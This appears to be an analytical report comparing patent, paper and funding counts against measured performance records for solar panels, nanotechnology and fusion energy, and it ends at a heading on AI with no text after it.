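Their forecast for solar panels shows how much uncertainty remains even with a long record. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. Extending that trend gives about $0.15 in 2030, in 2013 dollars. But the 95% range runs from about $0.02 to $1.20, and they put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

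Solar panels also give a rough idea of what patents can add. The patent estimate of k was 0.161 and the measured rate was 0.095, an error of 0.066. Yearly changes in panel prices had a standard deviation of 0.15, so an average of five changes has a standard error of about 0.15 ÷ √5 = 0.067, if the changes are independent. The patent estimate was therefore about as accurate as one based on six years of prices. With 33 yearly changes, the standard error falls to 0.026, and the price record is clearly the better guide.

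Patents are therefore most useful when a technology has little or no performance record but already has enough patents to analyse. Benson and Magee say an experienced analyst can estimate a technology's rate of improvement from patents in under three hours, whereas assembling performance data takes more than 30.

Patents might also improve forecasts for technologies with good records. Farmer and Lafond thought data on patents, production or research spending would probably reduce their forecast errors, but they did not test this. A fair test would be to add early citations or centrality to the same hindcasts, using only the patents available at the time of each forecast, and check whether the errors shrink.

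## Nanotechnology: counts that followed a label

By 2010 researchers had published hundreds of thousands of nanotechnology papers, but the field had no performance record of its own to compare that total with. The word "nanotechnology" could refer either to a capability that hardly existed or to a size.

### Machines or sizes

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology" with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, describes Drexler's central idea as a molecular system that brings reactive groups of atoms together in controlled positions, so that they bond where the designer wants. Living cells already build things this way, and Drexler thought engineers might eventually do it with other materials and designs.

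Governments adopted a much broader definition. In 2000 the US National Science and Technology Council defined nanotechnology as the control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, or the width of a few atoms. The United States announced its National Nanotechnology Initiative that year, and more than 60 countries later set up programmes, according to Suominen, Li and colleagues (2016), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Development of Next Generation Active Nanotechnologies*.

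In Drexler's sense of nanotechnology, the obvious test of capability is how many atoms a machine can put in the right place, how often it makes a mistake and how fast it works. There is no obvious test under the size definition, because it covers products that do different jobs. A transistor, a drug carrier and a dirt-repelling coating may all have parts 50 nanometres across, but transistors per chip can't be added to milligrams of drug delivered.

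The size definition also took in a lot of existing research. Milojević (2012), in *Multidisciplinary Cognitive Content Of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*, analysed 287,106 papers from 1981 to 2004, when yearly output grew more than 20-fold. Only 5.4% of the papers from 2000–2004 appeared in nanotechnology journals. The largest group, 16.2%, appeared in journals of condensed matter and applied physics, and most of the rest were in other long-established fields such as materials science and analytical chemistry. The total therefore depended heavily on which physics and chemistry papers an analyst chose to include. These papers weren't necessarily old work under a new name, because new fields often begin in old journals.

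### How the search made the trend

Nanotechnology's boundaries have been studied more carefully than those of most fields. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology spent ten years on what *Lessons from Ten Years of Nanotechnology Bibliometric Analysis* (Youtie, Porter and colleagues, 2016) calls the first systematic attempt to define and track a field of science and technology. Even so, the trend in nanotechnology patents depended on the search used to find them.

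Schmoch and Thielmann (2012), in *Cyclical long-term Development of Complex Technologies*, counted only patent applications filed under the Patent Cooperation Treaty or at the European Patent Office, to exclude purely domestic filings. They assigned each invention to the year of its first filing.

| Search | What it includes | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| B82, an international patent class | Core techniques for working at the nanoscale | The lowest total, with a recent decline |
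| Y01N, a tag that the European Patent Office introduced | Core techniques and specific applications | A much higher total, which declined after 2005 |
| About 40 linked keyword commands | Also inventions in which nanotechnology is only one element | The highest total, which rose strongly until 2007 and fell slightly in 2009 |

An analyst would have dated the peak to 2005 using the European tag and to 2008 using keywords, because the searches cover different stages between a laboratory technique and a product. A method for moving single atoms belongs in the narrow class. A display that uses nanocrystals is an application, and a tyre with one nanoscale ingredient might appear only in the keyword search. If interest moves from techniques towards products, the narrower counts will start to fall first.

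Among the current patent classes, B82B is the closest to Drexler's meaning of "nanotechnology". According to Trea's *NANO-TECHNOLOGY*, a guide to the classes, it covers structures made by manipulating individual atoms or molecules. B82Y, which replaced the European tag, covers uses of nanostructures.

The keyword and tag searches gave similar totals until about 2001, after which the keyword total grew much faster. Nanotechnology may have been spreading into more products, or applicants may have been adding a fashionable word to their patents, but the totals don't show which. Some keywords were also very broad. One search command matched words beginning with "submicro", which could describe features of several hundred nanometres, well above the official limit.

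The totals also obscured opposing trends. By 2009, patenting was falling in chemistry, biotechnology and optics but still growing in electronics. In chemistry, papers increased strongly as patents declined.

The US patent office published 827 applications in its nanotechnology class, number 977, in 2008, 1,499 in 2009 and 4,098 in 2012, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *2012 Remarkable Year for U.S. Nanotechnology Patenting* (2012). Applications are usually published after an 18-month delay, so most of those published in 2008 and 2009 date from 2006 to 2008, when Schmoch and Thielmann's keyword count for American applicants was falling. Part of the rise in class 977 probably came from examiners assigning the class more often. Four months after the first report, Foley & Lardner's *Update on Nanotechnology Class 977 Patent Filings in 2013* (2013) projected a 15% fall for the year,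 based on 16 weeks of data.

For 2006, four widely used sets of search terms found between about 46,000 and 87,000 nanotechnology papers in the same database, yet the ten most productive countries ranked in the same order under all four. The four sets shared many core terms. Suominen and colleagues note that such searches have come to find much the same papers, partly because scientists now use more words beginning with "nano" in their titles and abstracts. This makes the field easier to search, but it also means that an author can get a paper counted as nanotechnology by changing its title.

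### Firms and the nanotechnology label

Firms also had reasons to use the label, since public funding for nanotechnology grew tenfold in about five years. Woolley (2007) examined 1,682 firms in five nanotechnology directories and found that only 298, or 18%, had nanotechnology capabilities. Counting every firm in the directories would have overestimated the number of nanotechnology firms more than fivefold.

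For *Hedging your bets*, Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley (2013) interviewed 59 executives at 51 firms between 2004 and 2006 about how they used the nanotechnology label, then checked each firm's products and technology in public records. Of the 51 firms, 31 worked at the scale of 1 to 100 nanometres and 20 did not.

At firms without nanotechnology capability, 25% of executives claimed the label and another 46% hedged, for example by rejecting it in conversation but attending nanotechnology conferences. One chief executive, whose firm the researchers call Advanced NanoSupply, used its full name with some audiences and the initials ANS with others. Only 46% of executives at capable firms claimed the label. Many avoided it, some because they thought it suggested a company with no commercial products.

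These percentages imply that about 22 executives claimed the label, about 16 of them at capable firms. A list of self-declared nanotechnology firms would therefore have been right about three-quarters of the time but would have missed more than half of the executives at capable firms. The link between capability and labelling was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.28), though a sample of 59 could have detected only a fairly strong link.

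The sample was not representative. About a third of the firms were picked at random from directories and the rest came from referrals. All were in North America or Northern Europe, and more than three-quarters were start-ups. Every firm already had some association with nanotechnology, so the study could not include capable firms without one. The test of capability was also undemanding, because a firm passed if it worked at the nanoscale, regardless of how well its products performed.

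### The second boom that was forecast

Schmoch and Thielmann did not think falling patent counts meant that nanotechnology was finished. They relied on a pattern that Schmoch had found in 22 of 44 complex technologies that grew out of scientific research (*Double-boom cycles and the comeback of science-push and market-pull*, 2007). Patents in these fields rise while researchers explore a scientific advance. Sales are then disappointing relative to what firms have spent on research, and patenting falls. Later a breakthrough makes the technology useful, and patents rise again as firms develop specific applications. In robotics, the breakthrough was sophisticated computer control.

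The cycle is slow. For industrial robots and immobilised enzymes (enzymes fixed to a surface for reuse in factories), the first peak came about 15 years after the first visible activity, and the second boom began about ten years later. Counts of scientific papers changed direction before patent counts did, but sales did not follow this cycle. A fall in patent counts in such a field is therefore weak evidence that the technology has stopped improving, since researchers may be solving the problem that will start the second boom.

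The pattern is less useful for forecasting, because half of the 44 technologies did not follow it. An analyst who sees a first decline can't tell from the patent count whether the technology will follow the pattern. Other causes can also prolong a decline. For example, Schmoch and Thielmann describe a study of fuel cells for cars in which the main obstacle was that oil was still fairly cheap.

They forecast a shorter and shallower pause in nanotechnology than in other fields, followed by a second steep rise. They expected strong public funding and market demand to help researchers overcome the remaining scientific problems. They did not say how many years the pause would last.

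StatNano, a site that compiles nanotechnology statistics, reports in *Nanotechnology Patents in USPTO* (2022) that the number of nanotechnology patents granted by the US patent office grew by an average of about 40% a year from 2002 to 2014, but by only 1.7% a year from 2014 to 2021. The number of papers rose throughout. Given the delay between filing and grant, the slowdown in grants is roughly what one would expect if filings had levelled off around 2010.

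There was still no sign of a second boom in 2024. The US patent office granted just over 10,250 nanotechnology patents that year, according to StatNano's *Top 10 Countries by USPTO Nanotechnology Patents in 2024*. StatNano's earlier growth rates and its total of nearly 113,000 patents over 20 years imply roughly 10,000 a year from 2014 onwards. Nanotechnology accounted for about 3.2% of all US patents granted in 2024. Total grants hardly changed in 2025, according to Digital Science's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026), so a nanotechnology boom that year would have required a sharp rise in this share.

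The forecast was right that there would be no collapse, at least in American patent grants. But the pause lasted ten years, about as long as the interval in robotics, and it was expected to be shorter. The test isn't exact, because the forecast used international patent applications and StatNano counts American grants.

### The three-trillion-dollar market

Market forecasts were far more optimistic than the patent trend. The highest forecast that Schmoch and Thielmann cite put the nanotechnology market at almost $3 trillion in 2015, or about 5% of the world's output. The lowest estimate in the table below covers only novel nanomaterials and is less than a thousandth of that.

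| What the estimate covers | Estimated market |
|---|---|
| Novel nanomaterials, first source | $1.4 billion in 2010 |
| Novel nanomaterials, second source | $4.2 billion in 2011 |
| Nanomaterials and equipment for making or analysing nanostructures | About $50 billion in 2010 |
| All products that use nanotechnology | Up to $3 trillion in 2015 |

Most of the gap comes from definitions. The consultancy Lux Research separated basic nanomaterials, components that depend on them, and finished products that contain them. Sales of the materials equaled about 0.5% of sales of the finished products, and sales of the components about 20%. Suppose a phone sells for $500 and contains $100 worth of these components, which contain $2.50 worth of nanomaterials. The phone could add $2.50, $100 or $500 to the nanotechnology market, depending on the definition.

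Forecasts of nanotechnology sales were impossible to test. Official statistics track industries and products, and nanotechnology is neither, so the only sales figures came from private consultancies. By 2015 practically every computer and phone contained chips with features smaller than 100 nanometres, so the same forecast could seem correct if whole devices were counted and absurd if only materials were. A testable forecast would have listed the products in advance and stated how much of each sale to count.

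Even an accurate sales figure would have been poor evidence of capability. People would have bought phones in 2015 without any nanotechnology programme, and their spending does not show how much nanotechnology improved them.

### How the US programme measured success

The US government had similar difficulty judging its own programme. The National Research Council's *Triennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013) found that agencies reported progress in "largely anecdotal form", mostly as examples of successful projects. The agencies' data were in incompatible formats, which made them hard to combine.

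The spending figures were also hard to interpret. In most cases, agencies attributed part of their existing research to the initiative rather than running separate nanotechnology programmes. Many agencies might have paid for the same research without the initiative. The reviewers therefore wanted to know what value it had added, but the agencies' reports could not show this.

The council wrote that a metric needs both an accurate measurement and a tested model connecting it to the outcome people want. Without both, measurements have little value for managing a programme. The council also warned that relying on numbers alone could change researchers' behaviour for the worse, and it wanted experts to judge the results. The National Research Council had complained in its interim report that computing power had advanced faster than understanding, so that analysts could produce exciting graphics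 "whose meaning remains uncertain".

The council's own recommendations did not fully meet this standard. It asked agencies to publish nine sets of data each year. The most important was a list of every project, with its researchers and funding. The others covered publications and patents, citations and other signs of impact, students, use of shared laboratories, technology transfer, education, job advertisements and communications about safety. These data would have made the programme much easier to follow, but none of them measures how well any nanotechnology works. The council expected that models would later connect the data to outcomes.

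*Global nanotechnology development from 1991 to 2012* (Chen, 2013) reports that patents, papers and citations all increased after the US National Science Foundation began to fund nanotechnology research. The increase is consistent with the money producing useful work, but also with scientists relabelling their existing work as nanotechnology to win grants.

### Did nanotechnology disappear into other products?

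Defenders of the counts can argue that nanotechnology succeeded by becoming part of other industries. Suominen and colleagues report that its uses have mostly been incremental improvements to products such as computer chips, displays, paints and catalysts. Their makers have little reason to call them nanotechnology, so progress might have been steady even though the patent count was flat.

Computer chips have a performance record long enough to test this argument. American nanotechnology patent grants doubled about every two years from 2002 to 2014. The number of transistors on a chip grew at the same rate, but Bloom and colleagues found that it had done so since 1971, decades before the boom in nanotechnology patents. By about 2004, chip makers were mass-producing transistors with parts smaller than 100 nanometres. Their chips met the official definition of nanotechnology because they had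 kept shrinking transistors at the usual pace.

The two series diverged after 2014. Nanotechnology patent grants rose by only about 13% in total between 2014 and 2021. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had about 8 billion transistors in 2015, and its 2022 successor had about 80 billion on a chip only a third larger. The defence is therefore right that capability at this scale kept improving, but the patent count did not reflect this, and an analyst who inferred stagnation from it would have been badly wrong about chips.

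Research under the nanotechnology label may still have helped chip makers keep up their pace, which required a steadily growing research effort. Neither series can show what would have happened without the nanotechnology research.

Medicines and coatings are harder to test because their functions vary so much between products. The mRNA vaccines of 2020 used fatty particles roughly 100 nanometres across to carry genetic material into cells. This clear success at the nanoscale also came while American nanotechnology grants were flat.

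### Building with single atoms

Progress towards Drexler's original goal has been much slower, but researchers can now measure it directly. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). They did the experiments at 4 kelvin, or about −269 °C.

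The silicon starts out covered in hydrogen atoms. The researchers use voltage pulses to remove two of these at the target, which leaves two silicon atoms ready to bond. The carbon comes from a specially made molecule that carries a pair of carbon atoms capped by an iodine atom. The researchers remove the iodine and then position the target opposite the molecule. With the voltage off, they bring the two surfaces together in steps of 50 picometres (a twentieth of a nanometre) and take an image after each step. Once the carbon has bonded to the silicon, pulling the surfaces apart breaks the carbon's link to the molecule and leaves the pair on the silicon. The movement supplies the energy for the reaction.

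The researchers repeated the procedure to make an X-shaped pattern of 18 carbon atoms. They also added a second pair on top of the first to make four-atom chains, whereas in most earlier work with such microscopes, researchers could build only along a surface. They identified the structures mainly by comparing microscope images with simulations.

The success rate of each step measures performance, and the size-based definition of nanotechnology never included such a measure. The team needed four transfers to build two four-atom chains side by side.

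| Transfer | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| First pair extended to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Second pair extended to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the steps are independent and nobody repairs mistakes, the chance of completing all four is the product of the rates, or about 70%. For n steps that each succeed with probability p, the chance is

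pⁿ

At a 93% success rate per step, a 100-step structure would come out right only about once in 1,000 attempts. A builder would need a success rate of about 99.93% per step to have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps. Detecting and correcting errors would lower this requirement, but a useful machine would also have to work far faster and preferably at ordinary temperatures.

Automation may help with speed. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision. Drexler's factories are still a long-term goal, according to Ventura. In 1991 Drexler and two co-authors considered when molecular nanotechnology would arrive and answered, "No one knows." The patent and paper counts since then provide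 no basis for a more precise answer.

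## Fusion: money and papers against the triple product

Fusion researchers have a measure of progress that nearly everyone in the field accepts, which nanotechnology researchers lacked. They want to generate electricity by fusing light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. These form helium and release a fast neutron, but only in a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. The difficulty is getting more energy out of the plasma than goes into heating it.

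### The Lawson criterion and the triple product

In 1955 the British physicist John Lawson calculated what a useful fusion plasma would require. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, extend the calculation to a plasma that runs steadily. The plasma gains heat from outside and from the helium nuclei, which carry about a fifth of the fusion energy, while the neutrons escape with the rest. It loses heat through radiation and leakage, so at a constant temperature

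outside heating + helium heating = radiation + 3nTV/τ

Here n is the density of the fuel, T its temperature and V its volume. The energy confinement time, τ, is how long the plasma would take to leak all its heat at the current rate. Helium heating and radiation both depend on collisions between particles, so they grow with n², and for a given gain the outside heating does too. Dividing the power balance by n² leaves T and nτ as the only variables. A plasma twice as dense must hold its heat for only half as long, but extra density can't make up for a plasma that is too cold. The Lawson criterion is the combination of T and nτ at which helium heating alone covers all the losses, a condition called ignition.

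The triple product, n × T × τ, combines all three quantities in one number. Physicists give the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), each worth about 12 million degrees Celsius. Under ideal conditions, the requirement is lowest at 14 keV. There, a triple product of 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV·s/m³ gives a fusion gain (Q) of 1, meaning that the plasma releases as much fusion energy as its heaters deliver. Ignition takes 2.9 × 10²¹. At a density of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, roughly 250,000 times thinner than air, the confinement time needed for Q = 1 is

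4.6 × 10²⁰ ÷ (10²⁰ × 14) ≈ 0.33 seconds

For ignition it is about 2.1 seconds.

The confinement time is easy to confuse with how long the plasma lasts, and Wurzel and Hsu warn that advocates of a design sometimes inflate the triple product by using the plasma's duration instead. EAST, a Chinese machine, sustained a plasma for 1,066 seconds in January 2025. Its published results from earlier years give a confinement time of about a twentieth of a second, so this mistake could inflate its triple product about 20,000-fold.

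### From fusion gain to affordable electricity

A machine with Q = 1 would still be a long way from a power plant, because Q ignores the electricity lost in making the heat or laser light. Let a be the efficiency of the heating system and b the efficiency of turning the plant's heat into electricity. The electricity the plant can sell, divided by the electricity it uses to run itself, is then

ab(Q + 1) − 1

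Wurzel and Hsu assume that a is 0.7 and b is 0.4 for machines that hold the plasma with magnets. At Q = 1 the result is −0.44, so the plant would recover only 56% of the electricity it used. It would need a Q of about 2.6 to break even. Lasers are much less efficient (a = 0.1), so a laser plant would need a Q of 24. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant would need a Q of at least about 20 with magnets and 100 with lasers.

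Even net energy would not guarantee affordable electricity, which also depends on what the plant costs to build and how often it breaks down. Most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower demonstrated performance because they expect them to be cheaper or easier for the public to accept. A company's triple product is therefore evidence of how close it is to net energy, but not of what its electricity would cost.

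### The performance record

Wurzel and Hsu (2025) update their record of published results in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. The table shows some of the main results for tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold the plasma in a magnetic field.

| Tokamak | Year | Density (per m³) | Temperature (keV) | Confinement time (s) | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
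| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2.25 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Alcator A, United States | 1978 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 0.8 | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Alcator C, United States | 1984 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.5 | 0.052 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| JET, Europe | 1991 | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 18.6 | 0.8 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| TFTR, United States | 1995 | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ | 43 | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |

The best triple product rose about 40,000-fold between 1969 and 1995. On average it doubled every 20 months, an improvement rate of 0.41 a year, which is slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip. The record doubled about every 14 months up to 1984, but only about every four years from then to 1995.

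No tokamak has since beaten TFTR's result. *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), a report from the European Union's agency Fusion for Energy, instead names Japan's JT-60U as the record holder. The disagreement probably comes from different definitions of confinement time, which matter when a plasma is still heating up. When Wurzel and Hsu convert the figures to a single definition, JT-60U's best result, from 1998, is 5.6 × 10²⁰. Either way, the record dates from the 1990s.

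TFTR's record also shows that a high triple product does not guarantee a high gain. Its triple product was well above the ideal requirement for Q = 1, yet the gain in that experiment was only 0.16. The nuclei were three times hotter than the ideal temperature, the electrons were much cooler than the nuclei, and the published values describe only the centre of the plasma. JET reached the highest gain in any tokamak, 0.63, in 1997 with a lower triple product.

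Tokamaks did improve in other ways during the long pause. JET released 69 megajoules of fusion energy in one experiment in 2023, the most of any magnetic machine, though at a gain of only 0.37. France's WEST held a plasma for 1,337 seconds in February 2025, beating the record EAST had set a month earlier.

Stellarators, which use twisted magnets and can run continuously more easily than tokamaks, have also advanced. In May 2025, Germany's Wendelstein 7-X set a record triple product for long plasmas and sustained it for 43 seconds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Wendelstein 7-X sets new performance records in fusion research*. Tokamaks still hold the records for short plasmas, according to World Nuclear News' *Wendelstein 7-X sets new fusion performance records*.

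### Ignition by laser

The first machine to pass Q = 1 was the US National Ignition Facility (NIF), which is a laser facility, not a tokamak. Its lasers hit a metal case around a small fuel capsule, and the resulting X-rays crush the capsule. The fuel stays together for only about a tenth of a billionth of a second but is extremely dense. NIF's gain (Q) rose from 0.01 in 2013 to 0.09 in February 2021, 0.69 that August and 1.5 in December 2022.

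The gain rose so suddenly because fusion in the hot centre began to heat the surrounding fuel, which then fused as well. The triple product did not rise with it. NIF's highest value, 1.7 × 10²² in 2017, came with a gain of 0.03, while the August 2021 experiment had a slightly lower value and more than 20 times the gain. Ignited fuel blows itself apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time, so Wurzel and Hsu stop using the triple product for NIF at that point and use Q instead.

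Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF, reports that an experiment there on 7 April 2025 produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13. The lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules of electricity per shot, so even this experiment released only about 3% as much energy as the lasers drew.

In March 2026, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory still listed 8.6 megajoules as the record. A month earlier, NIF's director had reported that damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy (Brunton 2026, in *National Ignition Facility Update*). In April, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, approved a project to make the lasers more powerful (NNSA 2026).

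A 2015 forecast based on patents ranked fusion among the slower-improving technologies. The forecast looks right for tokamaks, whose record has not improved, but badly wrong for NIF, whose gain rose more than 100-fold between 2017 and 2025.

### Countries by money, papers and patents

Fusion for Energy compares five countries and regions. The citation averages for the EU and Japan in this table come from dividing its totals.

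| | Public funding, 2022–2025 | Private funding, 2022–2025 | Papers since 1950 | Citations per paper | Patent families in force or pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | €4.97 billion | €2.41 billion | 50,300 | 24 | 438 |
| China | €5.45 billion | €1.50 billion | 22,591 | 10 | 1,335 |
| European Union | €2.99 billion | €0.34 billion | 48,820 | 19 | 143 |
| Japan | €1.07 billion | €0.14 billion | 21,389 | 12 | 154 |
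| United Kingdom | €1.42 billion | €0.07 billion | 9,027 | 24 | 140 |

China leads in public funding and patents, and the United States leads in private funding and papers. Patents and public funding do not show which countries have the best results. An American laser has achieved the highest gain, a European machine in England has achieved the highest gain of any tokamak, and France has sustained the longest tokamak plasma. Fusion for Energy warns that its indicators "do not measure quality, efficiency, technological performance or maturity".

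The funding figures are rough. About €3.73 billion of China's public total is support for state-backed companies, and much of that is registered capital that may not have been paid in. CSIS's *Powering U.S. Innovation* puts China's public funding at $6.5 billion or more between 2023 and 2025, and notes that some experts estimate up to $13 billion. It compares this with $2.34 billion for the US Department of Energy's fusion energy programme. The US figure excludes NIF, the only machine to have passed Q = 1, because NIF is funded from the weapons budget.

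China's lead in patents also depends on which patents are counted. About 95% of its 1,335 families have no published member abroad, which leaves roughly 67 that do. The United States would have more such families than China if 16% of its own had a foreign member. PatSnap's *Fusion Reactor Patent Landscape 2026* uses a much narrower search and finds 214 families, a tenth of Fusion for Energy's total. The United States is the main place of filing in that search.

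The mismatch is even larger among companies and laboratories. Britain's Tokamak Energy has 85 patent families, more than any other applicant outside China. Its ST40 machine reached a triple product of 6.3 × 10¹⁸ in 2022, less than a hundredth of TFTR's. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, which operated JET, has only nine patent families, partly because the count excludes expired patents and therefore nearly all inventions from before 2006. For the same reason, the count can't show whether patents rose or fell during the decades when tokamaks improved fastest.

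### Did the counts lead or follow?

No consistent series of public budgets covers all the major countries since the 1960s, so any comparison for the early decades is rough. At first, spending rose after performance improved. After T-3's results, Princeton converted its main stellarator into a tokamak, and American spending on fusion rose steeply in the 1970s. The performance gains from that spending took many years to arrive. Construction of TFTR began in 1976, and the machine set its record 19 years later.

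In 1996 Congress cut the American fusion budget by about a third, and TFTR closed the following year. The United States did not build a replacement, so the cut was a good early indicator of the long pause.

From the late 1990s to 2020, no tokamak set a new record for gain or triple product, even though publishing and public funding continued. The EU published more fusion papers than any of the other four between 2006 and 2026, and China's share of citations nearly doubled. Since 2007, Fusion for Energy has signed contracts worth more than €7 billion, mainly for ITER, a huge international tokamak in France. Wurzel and Hsu do not expect ITER's main results until 2039, up to 32 years after those contracts were signed.

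Private investment is the only series that covers recent years in any detail. The Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, surveys companies every summer. The survey's total for the year to July 2025 was $2.64 billion, the highest since 2022 and 178% more than a year earlier, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*, which implies a total of about $0.95 billion for the year to mid-2024. Funding was high before NIF passed Q = 1 in December 2022 and fell by more than 60% afterwards.

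Funding then recovered to a record $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, bringing the six-year total to $14.24 billion (World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*). Some of this money was probably a response to NIF's results, since Inertia Enterprises, which raised $450 million, is developing laser fusion. But no private machine had come close to Q = 1 by then, so the record funding reflected expectations more than results.

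The survey also grew from 23 companies in 2021 to 56 in 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn*, and the latest edition was the first to include investment in companies that plan to sell shares to the public. ANS's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025) put cumulative funding for 77 companies at about $15.2 billion in September 2025, while the association's total two months earlier was $9.8 billion. An analyst who switched from the association's total to the ANS figure would find more than $5 billion of growth, much of it from the change of source.

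### Why the counts and the record moved apart

Tokamak records depend on a few large machines. Every tokamak triple product above 5 × 10²⁰ in Wurzel and Hsu's tables comes from JET, TFTR or JT-60U. TFTR closed in 1997 and JT-60U in 2008. JET ran until 2023, but its last campaigns were meant to produce longer plasmas and prepare for ITER, not to set records, so for most of the pause no one was running a machine to beat the record.

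Researchers can still publish plenty of papers on turbulence, materials or control using smaller machines, and they can also write about machines that do not exist yet. In June 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), the best-funded American fusion company, published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC, its planned power plant (Proctor (2026), in *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*). Such work may well have improved what researchers could achieve with a new large machine. If so, the flat record understates their capability, but nobody can tell by how much until one runs.

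Private investors were often responding to better magnets. In September 2021, CFS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a magnet made from a new kind of superconductor, and it reached 20 tesla. Three months later, CFS announced a $1.8 billion funding round. A tokamak can hold plasma at a pressure that rises roughly with the square of its magnetic field, so doubling the field allows about four times the pressure and, if the confinement time stays the same, about four times the triple product. The money therefore followed the measured performance of a component, not of a whole machine. Magnetic designs, mostly tokamaks, had received €10.1 billion of the €13 billion counted in Fusion for Energy's *Investment in fusion private sector initiatives reaches 13 billion EUR*, even though a laser had produced the only gain above 1.

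Patents also tend to cover components, so a company can patent a magnet, a laser or a fuel system years before it has a plasma. Some of these inventions have other uses. Shine Technologies has 39 fusion patent families and CFS has 41, but Shine's main business is medical isotopes and neutron testing. NEO Fusion, the Chinese state-backed company building a tokamak called BEST, has 209 patent families and no working machine. A rise in such patents may be good evidence of progress in superconductors or optics, but it doesn't show how close anyone is to net energy.

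### The case for watching investment

Comparing today's investment with today's records is arguably unfair, because the money pays for machines that have yet to run. History partly supports this objection. The large tokamaks that set the records of the 1990s, and later NIF, all required years of heavy spending before they produced any results. An analyst who followed construction budgets in 1980 would have known which machines to watch.

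The same analyst would have found it much harder to predict whether or when they would succeed. Construction of NIF began in 1997, and the laboratory hoped to achieve ignition by 2012 but didn't until 2022. The United States spent $372 million on another machine, the Mirror Fusion Test Facility, finished it in 1986 and closed it without running an experiment.

Private companies now promise much shorter lead times. CFS raised the $1.8 billion mainly to build SPARC, a compact tokamak that it plans to start in 2027. It raised another $1 billion in July 2026, the largest fusion round since its own in 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Wurzel and Hsu's projection for SPARC has a density of 4 × 10²⁰, a temperature of 20 keV and a confinement time of 0.77 seconds, for a triple product of 6.2 × 10²¹, nearly eight times TFTR's.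 In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, published on the company's own site, Shankland (2026) says SPARC will be the next machine after NIF to pass Q = 1.

### Results that would settle it

Fusion for Energy gives dates for several targets that could test whether the investment of the 2020s was an early sign of capability. It cautions that developers set many such targets themselves.

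| Machine | Target | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC, CFS | Start in 2027, then Q above 1 | Under construction |
| BEST, NEO Fusion | First plasma in late 2027 or early 2028, Q of 1 by about 2030 | Under construction |
| Orion, Helion | 50 megawatts of electricity for Microsoft by 2028 | Under construction |
| ARC, CFS | 200 megawatts for Google by the early 2030s | Planned |

SPARC is the clearest test, because researchers can compare its predicted values directly with measurements. If it passes Q = 1 in 2027 or 2028, the 2021 investment will have come six or seven years before the result, and the papers behind its design will have contributed much to that result. A first plasma alone would not count, since it would show only that the machine works. If SPARC runs at full power and stays below Q = 1, investors will have been wrong about the physics as well as the schedule.

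Helion should be judged by its metered electricity, after subtracting what the plant itself uses, rather than by its triple product. It plans to fuse deuterium with helium-3, a light form of helium, and to recover energy directly as electricity. This fuel needs a triple product of about 2.2 × 10²² for Q = 1, nearly 50 times the requirement for deuterium and tritium. But a plant that recovered 95% of its energy as electricity and heated its plasma with 90% efficiency could produce net electricity at a Q of only 0.5. Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 tables include no result from Polaris, Helion's current machine.

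About 70% of the companies in the 2026 industry survey still expect commercial fusion electricity by the 2030s (Physics World, *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*). The results private companies announced that year were far from this goal. In August, Fuse Energy Technologies reported the highest neutron output of any commercial fusion company, 1.27 × 10¹² in one shot (Proctor (2026), *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*). Even if every neutron came from deuterium-tritium fusion, the most energetic case, the shot released less than four joules, and NIF's record is more than two million times that amount.

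On 8 October the Canadian company General Fusion announced a "world first", a plasma hotter than 1 keV (MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026)). Tokamaks had passed that temperature in the 1970s, so the claim presumably applies only to General Fusion's type of machine. The result is progress from the 0.4 keV the company had published for an earlier machine, but it is about a fourteenth of the ideal temperature. The triple product also cannot be calculated from temperature alone.

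## AI over time: counts against measured model performance

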